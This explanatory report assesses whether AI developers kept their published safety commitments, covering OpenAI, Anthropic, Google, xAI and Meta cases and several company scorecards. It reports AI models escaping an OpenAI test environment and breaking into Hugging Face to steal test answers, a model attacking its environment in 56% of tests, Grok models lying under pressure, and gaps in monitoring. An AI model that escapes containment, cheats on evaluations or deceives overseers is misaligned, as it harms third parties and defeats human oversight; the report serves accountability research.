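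The rule was also badly designed. Anthropic had promised to stop at levels it had not defined, based on tests that could not give a clear answer, and had left itself to decide when the promise applied. Because the requirements rose sharply at a single point, a small difference in judgement could have decided whether Anthropic carried on as usual or paused for a very long time. Better tests and more gradual requirements would have reduced the pressure that Karnofsky described. Anthropic could have tried them without dropping the commitment altogether, for example by promising a delay of fixed length. Williams and Freund suggest other modest promises, such as requiring board approval to release models above a certain level.

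Even a well-designed pledge would not have solved the problem of acting alone. Karnofsky thinks some of Anthropic's competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity. They would be like the rival in the earlier two-company example that races whatever the other company does, so Anthropic would lose by holding back and its promise would change nothing. A company in that position has a reason to abandon even a clear, well-written rule, unless staff, customers or the law make abandoning it worse for the company than keeping it.

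This explanation fits the evidence best for long pauses, but it is still partly a prediction. Anthropic dropped the commitment before a rival had forced the choice, and its leaders argued that keeping it would do no good. If they believe that only collective action can work, as Williams and Freund argue, they should be campaigning harder for regulation than they appeared to be in early 2026. Anthropic also never made a smaller promise, such as a three-month delay with an outside body deciding when it applied, so it is unclear whether it would have kept one.

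## Commitments missed, reinterpreted or rewritten at OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta

Anthropic published both the old and the new wording of its pledge, so its critics mostly argued about whether the change was justified. In the cases of other developers, people also disagree about what the company promised and whether it kept that promise. The evidence ranges from a company's own test results to statements from unnamed employees.

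Several of these cases come from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that Gallagher wrote for. The group tracks changes to AI companies' policies and violations of them, and campaigns to hold the companies to their promises. This gives it an interest in finding breaches, so its claims need checking against the companies' own documents. One of its figures is mislabelled.

### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

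In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (announcement quoted in Fortune, 2024).

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team never received this. It got far less, out of an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Quartz reported that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. In May 2024 the team's two heads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year into the four years.

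OpenAI later said it was still keeping the commitment, which it described as covering safety work across the whole company. That description is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which introduced the new team and dedicated the computing power to "this effort" in the same sentence.

It is less clear how much computing power OpenAI promised. One of Fortune's sources said nobody had settled whether the promise meant 20% each year or 5% a year for four years. The percentage applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company meant 5% a year and its total computing power then tripled, the team's share of the new total would be only 1.7%. *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's second-hand summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2%, which might not breach the promise on the loosest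 reading.

The testimony of the people involved is better evidence, and it strongly suggests that the team did not get what it had been led to expect. But only OpenAI has the records that would show its total spending on safety research.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025, reasoning that a rival's careless release could raise the danger to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. The clause is stricter than the one Anthropic had adopted six months earlier. It requires OpenAI to remain more protective than the rival, which Anthropic's clause did not require of Anthropic. OpenAI must also "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and share information to show that its own safeguards are still better.

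The same framework also lets rivals' conduct influence a decision less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI does not have to invoke the competitor clause for this. It promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but may summarise or redact it.

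The clause weakened OpenAI's promise but did not break it. OpenAI did not invoke the clause for GPT-5.3-Codex or Astra, the two releases that tested the framework most, and maintained both times that it had met the ordinary requirements.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. When OpenAI uses a model at that level on a large scale internally, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages their work.

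OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company is activating the safeguards associated with High capability. Much further down, it says OpenAI's monitoring of internal use checked the model's activity only afterwards, so it could not prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which OpenAI has to justify its protections. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its framework and therefore California's SB 53, which has required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January 2026.

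OpenAI replied that it had to apply these safeguards only when High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. A spokesperson said that the model had not shown such autonomy and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). But OpenAI also admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes.

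The phrase OpenAI cites appears in the framework's entry for High cyber ability, but it is in the column that describes the danger. The column that lists the requirements contains no such condition. The framework also includes "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments OpenAI can use to justify its protections against a misaligned model, so OpenAI could have written the report and made that argument there. This suggests that a model's limited autonomy was meant to be part of the justification, not a reason to skip it.

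Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found the text unambiguous, and Gallagher reports that Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion. All three were judging it after the dispute had begun. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from April 2025, is more useful because someone with no stake in the dispute wrote it before any model had reached High in cybersecurity. It says the framework "probably" requires misalignment safeguards at that level for large-scale internal use, which matches the critics' reading but is less certain.

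OpenAI's admission is strong evidence that the safeguards were missing, and there is good but not conclusive evidence that it had committed to them. The timing also counts against OpenAI, because it could have amended the framework before the release but instead explained its narrower reading in the report published with the model. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating.

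The case also shows a drawback of holding companies to their ratings, which is that a cautious rating can expose them to complaints. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model warranted a High rating and chose it as a precaution. If it had chosen the lower rating, it would have owed no misalignment safeguards for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project would have had no basis for its complaint.

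### The Hugging Face break-in

The missing safeguards mattered more in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models worked on their own for days, which makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that they lacked long-range autonomy.

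But nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI wrote that it had focused its monitoring on the internal deployments and training runs it considered most dangerous, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

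OpenAI could still argue that it followed the framework's wording, since a test run may not count as "large-scale internal deployment". If it doesn't, the framework had a serious gap. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, which means it was testing the models' hacking abilities with weaker protections than those products had.

Calvin also argued that the models had already reached Critical, which should have halted their development, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said a plain reading pointed that way. But Johnston conceded that the threshold refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and that the break-in might not have involved the most severe kind. Under the framework, a model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The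 break-in looks closer to that test, though the models had not been asked to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. In August, OpenAI said it had assessed Sol as High, and it later described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical. It therefore never gave the unreleased model in the break-in a Critical rating. Outsiders have not seen the test results needed to judge whether it should have.

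The April 2025 framework also said that OpenAI expected to update its rules before any model reached the Critical level. OpenAI announced a rewrite on 18 August, eleven days after finding that it could not rule out that level for Astra, and then assessed Astra against the existing thresholds. The expectation was weaker than a promise, but OpenAI's main rule for its most dangerous models was a single line about halting development, and the company had to decide what that line meant while the models were already running.

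### Google's Deep Think update

In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

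The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run "additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher concludes that Deep Think had probably been running on the new model, and that people had used a frontier model for seven days while Google cited its predecessor's results.

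A rise from 31% to 85% on ARC-AGI-2 almost certainly counts as a material increase, so Google's promise probably required a new evaluation. ARC-AGI-2 does not measure dangerous abilities, and a model can sometimes score much higher just by spending more time on each problem, but the promise refers to performance in general.

If Google's second answer is true, it kept its promise to test the updated model, and its first answer was misleading. The account of both answers comes from the Midas Project, and the claim that Deep Think ran on an unannounced model is an inference from the release dates. There is therefore fairly good evidence that Google gave outsiders no results for the updated model at launch, but weak evidence that it failed to test it.

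### How Google and Meta changed their promises to stop

In its first framework, published in May 2024, Google committed to act if a model reached a warning level before protections were ready. It would put deployment or development on hold, or take other steps to keep the model from becoming dangerous without protection. In the February 2025 version, Google said only that its response might include a hold. It also said that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

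In its first framework, also from February 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached a critical level of risk. A model would reach that level if it could uniquely enable one of the catastrophes Meta had listed and Meta could not reduce the risk.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence gathered up to 3 June, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some had cited conditions relating to competitors. Its reviewers described this as moving the goalposts.

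This finding covers four companies in one sentence, so it does not show how far Meta went or what reason Meta gave. The index recommends that Anthropic and Google reverse their changes on pausing, but does not list this among its main recommendations for Meta. It also credits Meta with describing risks in more detail and adding provisions on loss of control. Meta may have weakened its promise to stop while improving other parts of its framework.

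Neither case is evidence of a breach, because a company breaks a promise to stop only if it continues with a model that has reached the stopping point, and the index's key findings describe no such model at Google or Meta. But if such a model appears, both companies will now find it easier to continue with it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have shown more interest in a joint pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that their interest depends on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that each can verify. None of the three companies offered to pause first, and the proposals did not define what would start or end a pause.

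### xAI's deadline and its limit on lying

The clearest breaches are at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Under the Seoul commitments, it had to publish a safety framework by the February 2025 summit. On 10 February xAI (2025) issued a draft that it expected to apply only to "future models not currently in development", and said it planned to update it within three months. Gallagher describes the draft as largely placeholders.

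xAI missed its 10 May deadline for a new version of its framework, as Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025) reported, citing the Midas Project. The dates on xAI's own documents show the delay. The finished framework is dated 20 August, 102 days after the company's own deadline and six months after the one it had agreed to in Seoul. In the meantime, xAI had released a major model, Grok 4. Its best defence is that it had described the three months as a plan.

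The August framework set a limit that anyone could check. xAI would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a test that gives a model a reason to lie and compares its answer with what it believes, which is measured separately. The rate covers only situations that pressure the model to lie, not its everyday answers. The limit is still lenient, since a model could lie in 49 out of 100 such situations and pass.

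xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 26 August, six days after the framework. The model's dishonesty rate was 71.9%. xAI wrote in its launch post that it had already released the model quietly the week before, under the codename "sonic", so people were using it at about the time the framework came out.

Accounts of the case disagree about what the percentages measure. Gallagher calls 71.9% a "MASK score" and gives a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, an "honesty rate" of 49%. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports the model card's 71.9% as a dishonesty rate. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) likewise reports "the rate at which the model lies", using a modified version of MASK. The 49% must also be a dishonesty rate, because Gallagher says it fell just below the limit, which applies to lying.

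| Model | Dishonesty rate | Below xAI's 50% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | Yes |

The Grok 4 Fast figures come from *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a Microsoft page for customers of its cloud service. Grok Code Fast 1 was apparently not the only exception, since people could also use Grok 4 Fast in the mode that exceeded the limit. On the page, Microsoft recommends turning reasoning on and adding instructions to be honest. The 49% result is also too close to the limit to be reassuring, because chance alone would typically move the result of a 1,000-question test by about 1.6 percentage points.

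xAI gave two reasons for releasing Grok Code Fast 1, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. It said the model was less capable than Grok 4 in areas that could be misused. It also said that people would use the model for coding and not as a general assistant, so the MASK result did "not currently pose serious concerns". The first reason has some force, because a weaker model can do less harm. The second is less convincing. A coding agent edits files and runs programs with little supervision, and its user relies on it to report honestly what it has done.

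The evidence of a breach is strong because both the limit and the result come from xAI itself. Its best defence is that the introduction to its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes the thresholds as ones that xAI "may utilize". If that wording excuses the release, the limit was never binding. The Future of Life Institute similarly found in 2026 that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. xAI has since replaced the framework, and says it expects significant changes to the June version as its models improve (xAI, 2026).

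### Cases in which companies held back

Companies have also delayed or restricted valuable models. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks.

The disruption went beyond Astra. Immediately after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let projects resume one by one. A significant number were still on hold on 18 August, and some small experimental training runs were still waiting on 1 September. OpenAI said the work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

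It also built a test based on the break-in, in which models faced very hard tasks and could try to cheat by attacking the systems around them. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. OpenAI therefore had some evidence before release that the new model was safer in this respect, although a model may behave differently outside a test.

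The framework probably influenced these decisions, because OpenAI tied its strictest controls to the Critical rating. But its influence is hard to separate from that of the break-in, which had just given OpenAI an urgent reason to improve its security regardless of the framework.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 is a clearer example of a company restricting a model before it had caused a public accident. Mythos could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. The Future of Life Institute reports that the model found thousands of them, in virtually every major operating system and browser, at a cost that could be below $50 a run. Anthropic limited access to Mythos and in June publicly released Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately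 more conservative" with that release.

Anthropic gave up sales by doing this after it had removed its pledge to pause, so companies can evidently restrain themselves without a binding promise. But a company gives up much less by restricting a finished model than by halting development, since it can still sell the model to selected customers and use it in its own research. Neither case shows what a company would do if safety required it to stop for a year.

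### The kinds of failure

Gallagher divides the failures into evading, ignoring and changing the rules. Most cases fit one of these groups, but some fit more than one, and the evidence is stronger for some cases than for others.

| Case | Kind of failure | Evidence that the company broke a promise |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's framework deadline | Promise kept late | Conclusive |
| xAI's limit on lying | Limit not applied | Strong |
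| OpenAI's 20% of computing power | Promise not carried out, then reinterpreted | Strong that the team went short; weaker on the amount owed |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Narrow interpretation | Good, but the wording is disputed |
| OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face break-in | Protection missing; possibly a narrow interpretation of Critical | Unclear without OpenAI's test results |
| Google's Deep Think | Narrow interpretation; results not published | Weak, since Google says it ran more tests |
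| Promises to stop at Google and Meta; OpenAI's competitor clause | Promise rewritten | None; the promises became weaker |

In these cases, companies fairly rarely failed outright to do what they had said they would. More often, they chose a convenient reading of a loose phrase or changed the text. The argument from competition would predict this, since either does a company less harm than an open breach. Clearer wording would have prevented some of the disputes. If OpenAI had written its condition about autonomy into the list of requirements, the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex would have been about whether the model met that condition.

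The strength of the evidence also depends on how precise the promise was. xAI has the worst record in the table partly because it set a date and a numerical limit, then published a result above that limit. Google's phrase "material increase in performance" leaves much more room for argument. A company that had set no limit on lying could have released a model like Grok Code Fast 1 without breaking any promise. Comparisons between developers therefore have to consider how much each one promised as well as how much of it each one kept.

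## Studies that score companies against their commitments

Cases like these become known because a watchdog, a journalist or the company itself draws attention to them, so they can't show how often developers keep their promises. To measure that, researchers have to ask the same questions about every company, including those nobody has complained about. Several groups have tried this, and they largely agree about which companies do best. But their scores measure different things, and a score of 50% does not mean that a company kept half its promises.

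### Turning eight pledges into 30 questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored 16 companies against the eight White House commitments of 2023: the 15 that had signed by September 2023, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on their wording. The commitment on red-teaming, for example, became three questions: whether the company's own staff red-teamed its models, whether outside experts did, and whether the tests covered every danger listed in the text.

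A company gets one point for each yes, and its score is the share of the 30 points it earns. The researchers gave a yes only if they found a public document from the company, by 31 December 2024, showing that it had done what the question describes. They did not count leaks, press reports or outside analysis. They read the companies' blog posts, model reports and policies, and used an AI search tool to look for more. If a question concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

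Two members of the research team separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing yes or no at random would agree about 50% of the time, so the scorers did much better than chance, but many questions evidently had no obvious answer.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording. For instance, the companies had promised to protect children without saying how. Meta got the point for this promise for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for a helpful step even if the company also did something that worked against it.

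### How a company gains or loses a point

One question about protecting model weights is whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats, such as an employee who plans to steal a model. The commitment in the White House text is to a "robust" programme. Under the scoring rules, the programme has to cover the company's own models or AI services.

Anthropic gets the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicates that it has an insider-threat detection programme. Salesforce sells insider-threat detection but does not clearly say that it uses the product to protect its own AI, so it gets no point. OpenAI also gets no point. Its entry cites an article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees", which suggests that the company was working on such a programme, but press reports don't count. Palantir gets the point without any evidence because the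 researchers did not consider it a frontier developer and gave it full marks on model weights by default.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate document, so OpenAI might have scored a one by adding a sentence to a policy. Anthropic received its point without anyone inspecting its programme. It would also have kept the point in May 2025, when it narrowed the range of insiders its security standard had to stop, because the score on this item depends only on whether a programme exists.

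### What the companies scored

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%) and Google (76.7%). Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores also varied widely across the eight pledges.

| Pledge | Number of questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and similar labels | 4 | 92% |
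| Public reports on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Protection of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The high score for watermarks is misleading because half the companies made no models that generate sound or images and received full marks by default. Palantir earned seven of its 14 points for safeguards on things it does not make. Its overall score was 47%, but it scored only 30% on the other 23 questions.

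The paper's two averages for model weight security also differ because of Palantir. The abstract gives 17%, which assumes Palantir scores zero, while the results section gives 22.9%, which assumes it gets full marks. Both averages are very low, but companies have a good reason not to describe their security in public, so the low scores are weak evidence that they protect their models badly.

The 34% score for rewards is more damaging because a reward for reporting weaknesses works only if outsiders know about it. A company that doesn't publicly mention a reward probably doesn't offer one. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on this pledge.

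The overall scores also depend on how the researchers divided each pledge into questions. The pledge on public reporting has seven questions and the one on rewards has two, so reporting counts three and a half times as much. If each pledge counted equally, the average would fall to 49%, and Microsoft would overtake Google.

Some of the pledges may not have applied to every company scored. The researchers judged Salesforce partly by a 2023 report on the XGen-7B model. If that model already existed when Salesforce signed, some pledges would not have covered it, because they applied only to models more powerful than existing ones.

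### Did signing make a difference?

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The July group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

Early signing by itself seems to matter less than being a large frontier developer with the staff to test models and write about them. Six of the seven early signers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, and those six averaged 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, was not a member and scored 36.7%, below the average for the later group. Forum membership also earned companies two points directly, for sharing information, but without the two questions that awarded them, the gap between members and other companies would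 shrink only from about 34 percentage points to about 30.

These scores don't show what the companies would have done without the commitments, because the researchers did not score developers that never signed or the signatories' conduct before 2023. The chemical industry's programme looked successful until researchers compared its members with other companies, and the AI commitments could also look less successful after such a comparison.

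Some of the points clearly did not result from the White House commitments. Meta earned two for work on climate change and education that it had described in 2022, and Salesforce earned one for joining a child-protection task force that dates from 2019. In other cases the commitments may well have had an effect. The commitments included setting up or joining a forum on safety standards, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in the month they signed. Researchers could learn more by answering the same 30 questions for 2022, and for developers that never signed, such as Mistral. If signatories improved much more than the others, the commitments would deserve some of the credit.

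### Grading what the frameworks contain

The Seoul commitments are simpler to check, because outsiders can see whether a signatory has published a safety framework. Even so, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that failed to publish one, while METR's list has six. The difference is probably due to the paper's inclusion of IBM and Samsung.

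A company can publish a safety framework that commits it to very little, so in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the contents of the 12 frameworks that existed at the time. Their 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and who is in charge. They scored each criterion from 0% for something the framework never mentions to 100% for an exemplary provision, with firm commitments scoring higher than phrases such as "we may consider". For example, one criterion is whether a senior executive is responsible for risk. Anthropic received 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, Microsoft received 25% for a Chief Responsible AI Officer whose duties its framework does not clearly define, and eight companies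 received 0%.

Overall, Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere 8%, the lowest score. The median was 18%. These scores are much lower than the White House scores, but the scale is much harder. Its criteria describe what a mature high-risk industry would promise, so a company could keep every promise in its own framework and still score 18%.

A developer that copied the best provision from AI companies' existing commitments on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore do much better without inventing anything. This is clearest for governance, where the best provisions would score 75% and the median is 20%. For measuring risk, the best provisions would score only 39%. SaferAI suggests that developers could borrow risk committees and internal audits from older industries, but that good methods for measuring the risks of frontier AI may not exist yet.

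Every company scored below 25% on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept. This also makes compliance harder to study. If company A makes ten specific promises and keeps eight, while company B makes two and keeps both, a study of compliance would give A 80% and B 100%, although A kept four times as many promises. A study that grades the text of the commitments would favour A, but A's score would be the same if it had kept none of them.

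xAI shows that this is a real problem. It received 75% for committing to tell the public about risks, and another 75% for its promises to whistleblowers. Yet xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share its test results. SaferAI acknowledges that it cannot detect poor follow-through, or good practices that a company keeps to itself.

G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta. Some of its promises are unusually firm, including a yearly external audit. But a company whose models are less advanced may never have to carry out the expensive parts of its framework. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

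Grading successive versions of a framework can reveal changes that a company does not advertise. Google DeepMind's framework once gave a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration. A later version referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and Google lost marks for the change. SaferAI had no data on accidents or misuse to test whether better frameworks reduce risk, so it had to assume that they do.

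### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index covers much more than voluntary commitments. The summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival), governance and information sharing. Besides commitments, the indicators cover lawsuits, military work, whistleblowing and scores on safety benchmarks. The previous edition was not primarily a compliance study either, although the title of its announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), suggests that it was.

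The Future of Life Institute collected public evidence and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence and gave letter grades, each in the areas they knew best. They decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each of the six areas, then averaged the six results. On its scale, an A is worth 4.0 and a D is worth 1.0.

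The table compares the results with those of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), published in December.

| Company | December 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
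| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) |

The changes at the top are too small to mean much. If one of five reviewers gives a company a D instead of a B in one area, its average in that area falls by 0.4 points and its overall score by about 0.07, more than twice the drop that took OpenAI from C+ to C. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed. The text of the summer edition even gives OpenAI's grade as C+ in one place.

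The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are large enough to take more seriously. For the first time since the first edition, xAI did not answer the survey, so some of its fall may reflect missing information. Reviewers also criticised what they could see, including tests with "gaping holes". Meta improved, but its move from sixth place to fourth exaggerates the improvement. Its December score would also have put it fourth, because xAI and Z.ai had fallen below that score.

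Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on the finding that four companies had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, which readers could not have guessed from the grades. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B− in the edition after it removed its pledge, although one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers liked the framework's detail and its provisions for outside review. Because a single grade combines these strengths with the lost pledge, readers have to check the comments to find out whether a particular promise survived.

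### Can a campaigning organisation grade fairly?

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI and aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, so it is not a neutral examiner. Its newsletter *Wrapping up 2025* (2025) presents the index alongside the results of a creative contest called Keep the Future Human. The institute chooses the indicators, the evidence and the reviewers. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable.

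A company that thinks such dangers are exaggerated could reasonably object that it is losing marks for its opinions. This applies especially to Mistral, whose leaders consistently downplay frontier risks, according to the index. Disagreeing with the institute about those risks breaks no promise, but Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework and has not done so. It also did poorly on safety benchmarks, which do not depend on its leaders' opinions.

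The two indicators also carry too little weight to explain Mistral's position. They are two of the ten in one of six areas, so if reviewers weighted all ten equally, they would make up about 3% of the overall score, or at most 0.14 points. Mistral was 1.68 points behind Google DeepMind. The institute's outlook could influence the scores more through the choice of areas, because existential safety makes up a sixth of the overall score and no company received more than a D+ in it.

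The outside reviewers, several of them well-known academics, are a partial protection. The institute says it chose people without conflicts of interest. But one of the seven, Sneha Revanur, is the founder and president of Encode, whose general counsel publicly argued that OpenAI had violated its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. This doesn't make Revanur's grades wrong, but OpenAI could reasonably want to see them separately.

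### Where the rankings agree and where they differ

The table shows the companies that appear in at least two of the three studies, including at least one rival of a well-known frontier developer for comparison.

There are nine of them.

| Company | White House commitments | Text of safety framework | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% | C |
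| Google | 76.7% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 66.7% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 18% | Not graded |
| NVIDIA | 50.0% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43.3% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in every column. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent studies would provide, because all three rely heavily on what the companies publish. The Future of Life Institute also used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade safety frameworks, though its own reviewers decided the grades.

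The studies disagree most clearly about Google and Meta. Meta scores one point higher on the text of its framework because it describes specific ways a model could lead to catastrophe and commits more firmly to monitoring models after release. Google's framework leaves more to the company's discretion. Google does better on the index, which also covers testing, research and harm to users. AI Lab Watch, another broad scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The broader scorecards are therefore a better guide to how Meta behaves than the framework scores, which measure what it has promised.

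The studies' methods also differ in how they handle undisclosed information. Wang and colleagues gave companies no points for security measures they had not disclosed, while the Future of Life Institute left the protection of model weights out of its index because companies so rarely publish anything about it. Neither method shows which companies' models are easy to steal.

Testing models directly can reveal some of what the documents leave out. The results of FAR.AI's automated attacks were consistent with the high rankings of Anthropic and OpenAI and the F for xAI. But Google's model was also easy to break, even though Google received the same grade as OpenAI.

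## System cards and risk reports: what disclosure about a model can and cannot show

The scorecards depend largely on what companies publish about themselves, and the most detailed of these publications are system cards and risk reports. A system card is a developer's report on one model, usually published at release. Companies publish risk reports every few months to explain how dangerous they believe their models are and why they consider the risk acceptable.

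System cards and risk reports have revealed failures that outsiders were unlikely to find otherwise. They do less to constrain a company's decisions, because the company chooses most of the evidence and has usually acted before anyone outside reads it.

### Reading a system card

A typical card describes what the model can do, how it scored on tests for dangerous abilities, how often it refuses harmful requests and how it held up against jailbreaks. It also gives the level of protection the company chose and often includes a summary by an outside tester. The company runs most of the tests before it decides to release the model, but it usually publishes the card when it releases the model.

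Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, includes a short assessment of how well Mythos 5.1 can do AI research. METR (2026) did the assessment unpaid, with access to the model for 10 business days. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own, such as an open-ended research task and a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly.

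Readers can check that METR did this work, because it published the same summary on its own website and explained the terms. Other researchers could give the model a similar training contest, though most can use only Fable 5.1, the version with stronger safeguards. A card can also let readers check a company's reasoning. OpenAI reported Astra's biology scores with and without refusals counted as correct, so readers could see that one result depended on that choice.

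Readers have to trust Anthropic about most of the 212 scores and the answers to the questionnaire. METR could look for inconsistencies with earlier models, but it could hardly have repeated all those tests in two weeks. The card also leaves out METR's first draft. Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version, so readers see only what both organisations accepted.

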